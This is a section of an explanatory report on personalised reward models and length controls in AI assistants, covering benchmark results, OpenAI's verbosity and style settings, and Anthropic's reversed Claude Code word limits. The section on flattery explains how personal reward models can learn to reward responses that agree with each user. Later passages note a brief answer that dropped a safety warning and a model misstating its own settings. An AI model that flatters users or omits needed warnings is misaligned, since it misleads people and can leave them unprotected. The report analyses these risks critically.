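### How large the gains are

The table compares each method with a shared reward model from the same experiment. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model ranks the user's preferred answer higher.

| Method | Users | Shared | Personalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices in the prompt | Four simulated types, 4 comparisons each | 58.4% | 60.5% |
| Test-time training | Same | 58.4% | 64.0% |
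| Test-time training | Two simulated types, 4 comparisons each | 49.9% | 75.4% |
| Swap-guided vector | Four simulated types | 57.4% | 62.2% |
| Variational factorisation | Very diverse simulated users | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Variational factorisation | Real people (PRISM), about 6 conversations each | 60.1% | 61.8% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | Real people (PRISM), about 3 conversations each | 64.4% | 64.9% |
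| Meta Reward Modeling | Real people (Reddit summaries), 50 or 100 comparisons each | 67.8% | 68.8% |

Rows from different papers are not comparable, even when the datasets share a name. Kim and Kim's shared model scored about 62% on their version of the two-type data, while Wang and colleagues' shared model scored 50% on theirs.

Gains from conditioning range from 2 to 25 points with simulated users and from half a point to 2 points with real ones. Simulated users follow fixed rules consistently, and researchers can make those rules as different as they like. When Lee and colleagues made their simulated users more alike, the gain fell from 4.9 points to 1.9. Simulation is still useful because researchers know the users' true preferences. Wang and colleagues needed that knowledge for their label-swapping test, so they could not have run it on real people. Simulation can test whether a method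 can recover a preference, but it can't show how much real people differ.

The figures here for Meta Reward Modeling are lower than its headline results of 65.3% on PRISM and 69.6% on the summaries, which come from a version built on a newer reward model than most of the rival methods used. On PRISM, none of the five earlier personalised methods that Cai and colleagues tested beat the shared model. Training the shared model on PRISM's users as a group had raised its accuracy from 59.5% to 64.4%, about ten times the gain from learning each user's preferences.

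Sparse data is one likely reason. Three conversations are too few to establish a user's preferences, and by the arithmetic of the length example, even 50 comparisons may give only a rough estimate. Still, the methods can learn something from very little data. On PRISM, Lee and colleagues' method had its largest lead over the best competing method, 1.9 points, when each new user had supplied a single comparison.

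Personalized reward models still serve unusual users badly, though these users have the most to gain from them. For the tenth of PRISM users whose preferences it predicted worst, Meta Reward Modeling was right about 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Chance explains part of this, since some users with only a few test conversations will look harder to predict than they are. The method's extra emphasis on hard users raised the figure by less than a percentage point.

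### From a personal score to an answer

The quickest way to use a personal score is to pick the highest-scoring answer in best-of-n sampling. Changes in a user's preferences take effect at once because the assistant doesn't need retraining, but it must generate n answers to every question. Lee and colleagues found that better personal scores led to better selections on PRISM, even for users with three to five past comparisons.

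Training the assistant on the score reduces the compute needed to run it afterwards, but the assistant must also receive z as input. Otherwise it has to give everyone the same mixture of answers, which brings back the averaging. In the length example, suppose the reference model gives the short and long answers equally often and β is 0.1. If z identifies the user, then by the KL optimum formula the assistant gives the short answer 95% of the time when w is −0.5 and 5% of the time when w is −0.2. Without z, an assistant trained on equal numbers of both users optimizes for the average w of −0.35 and gives each answer half the time.

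Personal scores bring a further complication, which is that some users' scores vary more than others'. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Correctness to Preference*, handle this in training agents, which are assistants that plan and use tools. They keep a general-quality score apart from the personal one, and measure an answer's personal score against what is normal for that user:

$$A = w_{\text{base}}\,A_{\text{base}} + w_{\text{pers}}\,\frac{R_{\text{pers}}-b_u}{\text{spread}_u}$$

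A_base measures how the answer's general quality compares with that of the other answers in its group, as in GRPO. The baseline b_u is usually the group's average personal score, but it can't fall too far below the user's running average. An answer that beats this baseline by 0.05 gets a personal part of 1 if the user's scores typically vary by 0.05, but only 0.25 if they vary by 0.2. With both parts weighted 0.5, an answer with a personal part of 1 and a quality part of −1.5 gets a total of −0.25, so training discourages it even though the user would like it.

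A reward model with higher benchmark accuracy isn't necessarily better for selecting responses or training an assistant. Ma and colleagues used each of six general reward models for best-of-16 selection and for PPO with a 0.5-billion-parameter assistant, then had a judge score the results against the users' criteria. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and final quality was 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for PPO. Ma and colleagues call these correlations strong, and they are higher than those for the older benchmarks they compared, but with only six models either could easily be due to chance. The least accurate model led to the second-best answers with both methods.

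In the same experiment, training was less reliable than selection. With every reward model, selection raised the average score from the untrained assistant's 0.14 to between 0.18 and 0.23. Training with PPO raised it to 0.33 with two of the reward models, but lowered it below 0.14 with two others. Over-optimisation is the likely cause, because Ma and colleagues had set the KL penalty to zero.

### Flattery, narrowing and privacy

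People often prefer responses that say they are right, so a reward model trained on their choices can learn to reward agreement. A reward model shared across users has this fault too, but users on opposite sides of a question partly cancel each other out. A personal reward model can learn which side each user is on and reward responses that agree with them.

The best way to keep a reward model from learning that a user wants agreement is to allow personal weights only on chosen attributes, such as length, detail and formality. Learned features and vectors could encode a preference for agreement, because nobody chose what they represent. Even a length weight needs checking, because agreement tended to take fewer words in Lamparth and colleagues' data, so a strong preference for brevity might also favour agreement. Scoring factual quality separately, as Zhang and colleagues do with general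 quality, also helps, provided that score counts enough to override the personal one.

Personalisation can also narrow what people see. Once the model estimates a user's w at −0.5, the assistant shows mostly short answers, and choices between two short answers give almost no information about w. The estimate then persists long after the student has stopped driving and started revising. A developer can counter this by occasionally offering a longer answer, giving recent choices more weight, and letting the user reset or override the estimate. None of the experiments here followed people long enough to show how serious the problem is or whether these measures solve it.

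The privacy risk differs greatly between designs. Past comparisons include the user's questions, which may concern their health or their marriage. A written preference or a length weight holds far less, and the product can delete the comparisons once it has computed the weight. A vector or a set of adapted parameters lies in between. It is computed from what the user read and chose, so it may not be as anonymous as it looks, and the papers on these methods report accuracy and speed but not how much someone could reconstruct. Users can also read and correct a preference such as "prefers short answers", which they can't do with a list of several hundred decimals.

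### How much of this work tests length or detail

Very little of this evidence is about response length. The simulated users in the two-type and four-type datasets judge responses on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness or instruction-following. Lee and colleagues' very diverse users come from the PersonalLLM dataset, where simulated users follow different mixtures of ten existing reward models. PRISM and the Reddit summaries record which text a real person preferred overall, so length surely matters in some of the choices, but the accuracy figures don't separate those choices from the rest. Lee and colleagues mention conciseness as an example of a style that a shared feature might capture, but they didn't measure whether one did.

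Personalized RewardBench comes closest to testing detail, because its criteria describe what an answer should cover. For example, a question about a problem at work has a criterion about communicating with a supervisor. A reward model that applies such criteria well measures how informative an answer is for a particular reader, but not how much that reader wants to read, since an answer twice as long could meet every criterion.

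In a simple, direct test, a team could write each answer at three lengths with the same main facts, have a few hundred people choose between them on their own questions, and fit w from each person's first 5, 10 or 50 choices. The team could then predict each person's later choices and compare the predictions with those from two simple alternatives, a shared length preference and the person's reply to the question "Do you usually want short or detailed answers?" The test should also cover each person's choices in different settings, such as on a phone and at a desk. If w varies more between one person's settings than between people, the assistant would do better to learn what length suits the setting than what length suits the person.

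## Setting the default and releasing the controls

A developer who has built a length control still has to decide how users will come across it and how long answers should be for users who never change it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described such decisions, including some that Anthropic reversed within weeks.

### OpenAI's verbosity setting

Programmers can set a verbosity parameter when their software sends a request to one of OpenAI's models. The default is medium, and OpenAI describes the parameter as influencing the level of detail without setting a hard limit. Programmers who need a hard limit can also cap the number of tokens, but this may cut the answer off.

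In a guide to GPT-5's controls, OpenAI ran GPT-5 mini once at each setting on two requests and counted the output tokens:

| Request | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poem about a boy and his first dog | 560 | 849 | 1,288 |
| A Python program that sorts a million random numbers | 575 | 943 | 2,381 |

These counts probably include hidden reasoning, because the low program's 14 lines of code are far too few to account for 575 tokens. The visible answers therefore differ in length by more than the table shows.

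The programs also differ in what they do. At the low level, the program sorts the numbers and reports the time taken. The medium one also checks that the result is in order, and the high one adds command-line options and a choice of two sorting methods. Someone who wants a thorough program with a short explanation would have to ask for it in words. OpenAI concludes that the setting preserves correctness and reasoning quality, but one output per level can't establish that.

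OpenAI's guides explain what the setting does but not how it works inside the model, though users have offered guesses. The forum thread *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API* began with a complaint that low had no effect on GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off. One reply reports that OpenAI adds a hidden line to the prompt setting a desired "oververbosity" from 1 to 10, where low is 1, medium is 2 and high is 5. If so, the setting resembles the ratings that SteerLM puts in the prompt, and the small step from 1 to 2 might explain why GPT-5's low and medium answers about the sky were almost equally long. But when simonw (2025) asked GPT-5 for its current value, the model answered about 3 out of 10. Models can invent such details about themselves, so neither report is conclusive.

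OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* still recommends the verbosity parameter for setting a default level of detail. Its successor, *Using GPT-6*, says that GPT-6 keeps GPT-5.6's existing capabilities, but it doesn't mention verbosity, even among its examples. For style, it advises describing the writing you want in the prompt. Developers moving an application to a GPT-6 model would therefore need to test whether the parameter still has any effect. Temperature, the old control for variety, is no longer available when GPT-6 models reason, so it can't be used with GPT-6 Astra, which always reasons.

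The GPT-5.6 guide also warns that an old instruction such as "Be concise" can make answers too brief, because GPT-5.6 already writes less than GPT-5.5. It suggests telling the model what to keep (required facts, decisions, caveats and next steps) and what to cut first (introductions, repetition, generic reassurance and optional background). This is better than a word limit alone because it tells the model to cut the least useful material first. One prompt suggested for GPT-6 conflicts with this advice. It is meant to stop an agent from pausing unnecessarily, but it also forbids unsolicited warnings about hypothetical risks. If a developer copied it into a health assistant, the assistant could omit caveats that the GPT-5.6 guide recommends keeping.

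### Settings in ChatGPT and Claude Code

People who use ChatGPT directly get a different set of controls. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* lists four qualities that users can set to More, Default or Less: warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis. These controls date from December 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. None of them sets length, and OpenAI intends answers with less warmth or enthusiasm to stay as long and complete as before, a sensible aim that is easy to test.

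"Efficient", one of the base styles described in OpenAI's *Customizing your ChatGPT personality*, is the closest thing to a length setting. The sample answer to the question of whether ants farm fungi is 78 words long in the default style and 37 in Efficient. The shorter answer keeps the central facts but omits leafcutter ants and how ants protect their crop.

The Efficient style also changes the tone. Its sample reply to someone worried about an unanswered message begins, "You are assuming intent from silence." A user who wants short but kind answers could combine Efficient with more warmth, or write a custom instruction. When a user asks ChatGPT for something like an email or code, the output's style depends on the request and its context, not on the base style.

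| Setting | Where | Values | Intended effect on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | OpenAI's interface for programmers | Low, medium, high | Direct |
| Base style | ChatGPT | Default and six others | Shorter with Efficient |
| Characteristics | ChatGPT | More, Default, Less | None for less warmth or enthusiasm |
| Effort | ChatGPT | Instant to Extra High, plus Pro | Fuller answers at higher effort |
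| Effort | Claude Code | Several levels, including medium and high | Mainly more reasoning |

In ChatGPT, effort is partly tied to length. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) introduces a slider for effort and says that a higher setting should feel like the model taking extra time to give a more comprehensive answer. A user who wants a hard question thought through and then answered in two sentences still has to say so. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, lets users change effort with a slider or in a settings file and displays the current level on screen.

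### Shorter default answers in ChatGPT

On May 5, 2026, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model, GPT‑5.3 Instant, with GPT‑5.5 Instant, which was meant to be less wordy and less heavily formatted. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.5 Instant as ChatGPT’s New Default Model* reported that the new model used about 30% fewer words. But the figure in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) comes from a single pair of sample replies to a user who wants a coworker to "quit yapping". The new model's reply has 30.2% fewer words and 29.2% fewer lines.

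OpenAI says the new model's answers are tighter without losing substance. Yet in its caption to this example, OpenAI concedes that the longer reply was more complete, particularly in its list of things not to do, and argues that a casual question didn't need so much. That may well be right, but the example still trades completeness for brevity rather than just removing waste. In a later update to GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI again aimed for fewer overlong and bullet-heavy responses. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* quotes a description of the earlier version as "too bullet pilled".

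On August 6, OpenAI updated GPT‑5.6 Sol for paying users to fit the amount of detail to the question. In OpenAI's example, a user in San Francisco asks whether they can cycle to Ocean Beach after work without getting soaked. GPT-5.5 Instant's first reply is about 175 words and covers rain, wind, temperature and mist. GPT‑5.6 Sol's is about 70 words and says the user will probably stay dry, mentions the headwind and recommends a light layer.

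The older reply ends with a warning, missing from the new one, that an official hazard notice was in effect at the beach because of high surf and rip currents. OpenAI considers the shorter reply stronger because it keeps only what the rider needs. The rider asked about rain, and the warning matters only if they go near the water, but then it could matter far more than anything else in the reply. The new reply also had room for it. "Stay out of the water: rip currents are dangerous today" takes ten words, and the new reply uses 20 to offer to watch the forecast.

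### Whether brevity reduced the errors

OpenAI reports fewer factual errors with both releases. It says GPT‑5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine and law, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in difficult conversations that users had flagged. For the August update, it says responses with at least one factual error were 68% less common with GPT‑5.6 Sol than with GPT‑5.5 Instant on financial, medical and legal prompts, and about 62% less common with GPT‑5.6 Luna, the model for free users.

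Shorter answers may have contributed to the drop in errors, since the experiments on biographies found that precision falls as answers lengthen. But these releases also made other changes, any of which could have reduced errors regardless of length. GPT‑5.5 Instant was a more capable model that also made better decisions about when to search the web, and the August update improved the use of sources.

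The measures also depend on length. If the old model makes 30 claims per answer and 10% are false, it averages three false claims per answer. If the new model has the same error rate but makes only 21 claims, it averages 2.1 false claims, which is 30% fewer. The share of responses with any error also falls when answers are shorter. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, 18% of 20-claim answers contain an error, compared with 10% of 10-claim answers. In both cases, readers see fewer errors only because the answers contain fewer claims.

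OpenAI could separate the effect of shorter responses from that of a better model by running the old and new models on the same prompts, at both the old and the new length, and reporting the share of claims that are false. Suppose 10% of the old model's claims are false at the old length and 9% at the new length, while the new model's figures are 7% and 6%. Shortening would then account for one percentage point of the four-point improvement, and the better model for three.

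### Anthropic's word limits in Claude Code

Anthropic isolated the effect of a brevity instruction, but only after releasing it, as *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes. Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to be verbose, which Anthropic says made it smarter on hard problems but used more tokens. To reduce the verbosity, Anthropic combined extra training with changes to the product and system prompt.

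One line in Claude's prompt set a limit of 25 words between tool calls, such as running a command or opening a file, and 100 words in the final response unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested the line for several weeks, found no regressions in the evaluations it ran, and released the change with Opus 4.7 on April 16.

Users were already complaining that Claude Code had got worse. To investigate, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20, four days after releasing it.

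This is better evidence about brevity than either of OpenAI's releases, because the model stayed the same while the instruction changed, but it is still weak. Anthropic reports the drop on only one of the evaluations, gives no margin of error, and attributes the harm to the line in combination with other prompt changes. It also doesn't identify which limit caused the harm. The 25-word limit is the more likely cause, because it had no exception for difficult tasks, and a model may use the text between tool calls to work out what to do next.

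A loss this small is easy to miss. Suppose the 3% means three percentage points and Claude normally completes 70% of the tasks in a test. With 500 tasks per prompt version, the standard error of the difference is about 2.9 points, so a real three-point drop is hard to tell from noise. Giving both versions the same tasks helps. If their results differ on 15% of tasks, about 1,300 tasks give an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Any report of "no regression" should therefore include the smallest regression the test could have detected.

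Two other problems made the complaints harder to interpret. On March 4, Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort. Then, from March 26 to April 10, a bug in some sessions deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive. The model was repeating itself because it had no record of what it had already worked out, which a repetition penalty would not have fixed. The three changes reached different users at different times and together looked like a vague general decline.

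Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. It will also put any change that might reduce intelligence through a trial period and release it gradually. More of its staff will use the public version.

### Whether people change the default

The change to reasoning effort on March 4 provides rare evidence about how people treat defaults. Some users had found that Claude Opus 4.6 thought so long at high effort that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the model was slightly less intelligent at medium effort but much faster on most tasks, so the company made medium the default and explained why in the product.

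Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added a notice at startup and made the effort selector more visible, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7, after users said they would rather have higher intelligence by default and choose lower effort for simple tasks.

Most people stayed on medium, but the complaints suggest that this didn't mean they liked it. The people who complained may not be typical of those who stayed, though. These were also users of a programming tool, who are presumably more comfortable with settings than most people. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* similarly reports, without figures, that people largely ignored ChatGPT's model switcher, and expresses doubt that more controls help.

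If few people change settings, the default matters more than the control. Suppose 60 of 100 users want long answers and 40 want short ones, but only one in ten of those who dislike the default changes it. With a long default, 36 people get answers of a length they don't want. With a short default, 54 do. Choosing the long default therefore spares 18 people, while offering the control spares only four under a long default or six under a short one.

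Users do pay more attention to some choices. In September, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced a new default for health data, under which ChatGPT can use connected information without asking each time. OpenAI's reason was that more than 70% of the feature's users had already chosen this setting. People may decide more readily about access to their medical records than about the length of an answer.

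A developer can tell whether users prefer a setting or just haven't changed it by randomly assigning new users different defaults. If 85% keep medium when they start on medium, and 85% keep high when they start on high, most of them are just keeping the default they were given. To learn more than the settings show, the developer could then ask a sample from each group whether their recent answers were too long, too short or about right.

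### An acceptance test for a control

The following test is a proposal. Its pass marks are starting points that a team should adjust to its product and finalize before seeing any results.

| Requirement | What to run | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Settings are ordered and distinct | The same 300 requests at every setting | Each step lengthens at least 90% of answers, by a median of 30% or more |
| Quality holds at each setting | Blind comparison with a plain instruction to write the same length | No worse by more than a margin set in advance |
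| Untargeted behaviour is stable | Checks of factual accuracy, stated confidence, agreement with mistaken users, tone and formatting | No meaningful change beyond the variation between repeat runs |
| Explicit requests win | "One sentence" at high, "five paragraphs" at low | Obeyed as often as with no setting |
| Necessary warnings survive | 300 requests that each need a warning | No omissions at any setting |
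| Users find and use it | Ask people to make the assistant briefer, then follow them for a month | Most find the control unaided, and most who change it keep the change |

GPT‑5's answers about the sky would fail the first requirement because their length rose only from 87 words at the low setting to 95 at medium, although one question is weak evidence. The check should count only the visible answer.

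Tests of a length control should compare the quality of answers of equal length, because a short answer can't contain everything in a long one. They should also check behaviour the control isn't meant to change, in case it shortens answers by making them more confident or more agreeable.

Explicit requests should override the setting during a conversation as well as in a single message. If a user on the low setting asks for a full explanation of one point, the next answer should be full. The team should decide deliberately whether the answer after that returns to the low setting. The team should also test requests in ordinary language, such as "walk me through it", because few people name a word count.

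Experts should decide which warnings are necessary before they see any answers, or they may excuse whatever the model left out. Whether an answer about Ocean Beach needs to mention rip currents would be a good case for them to debate. If the model omits no necessary warnings in 300 independent trials at a setting, the team can be 95% confident that the true omission rate is below about 1%. That may not be low enough for an assistant that answers medical questions, and 3,000 trials without an omission would lower the bound to about 0.1%.

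A control that passes should still go to a small share of users first, with no other change in the same release, so that the team can tell what caused any complaints and quickly reverse the release. The team should also repeat the whole test for each new model.
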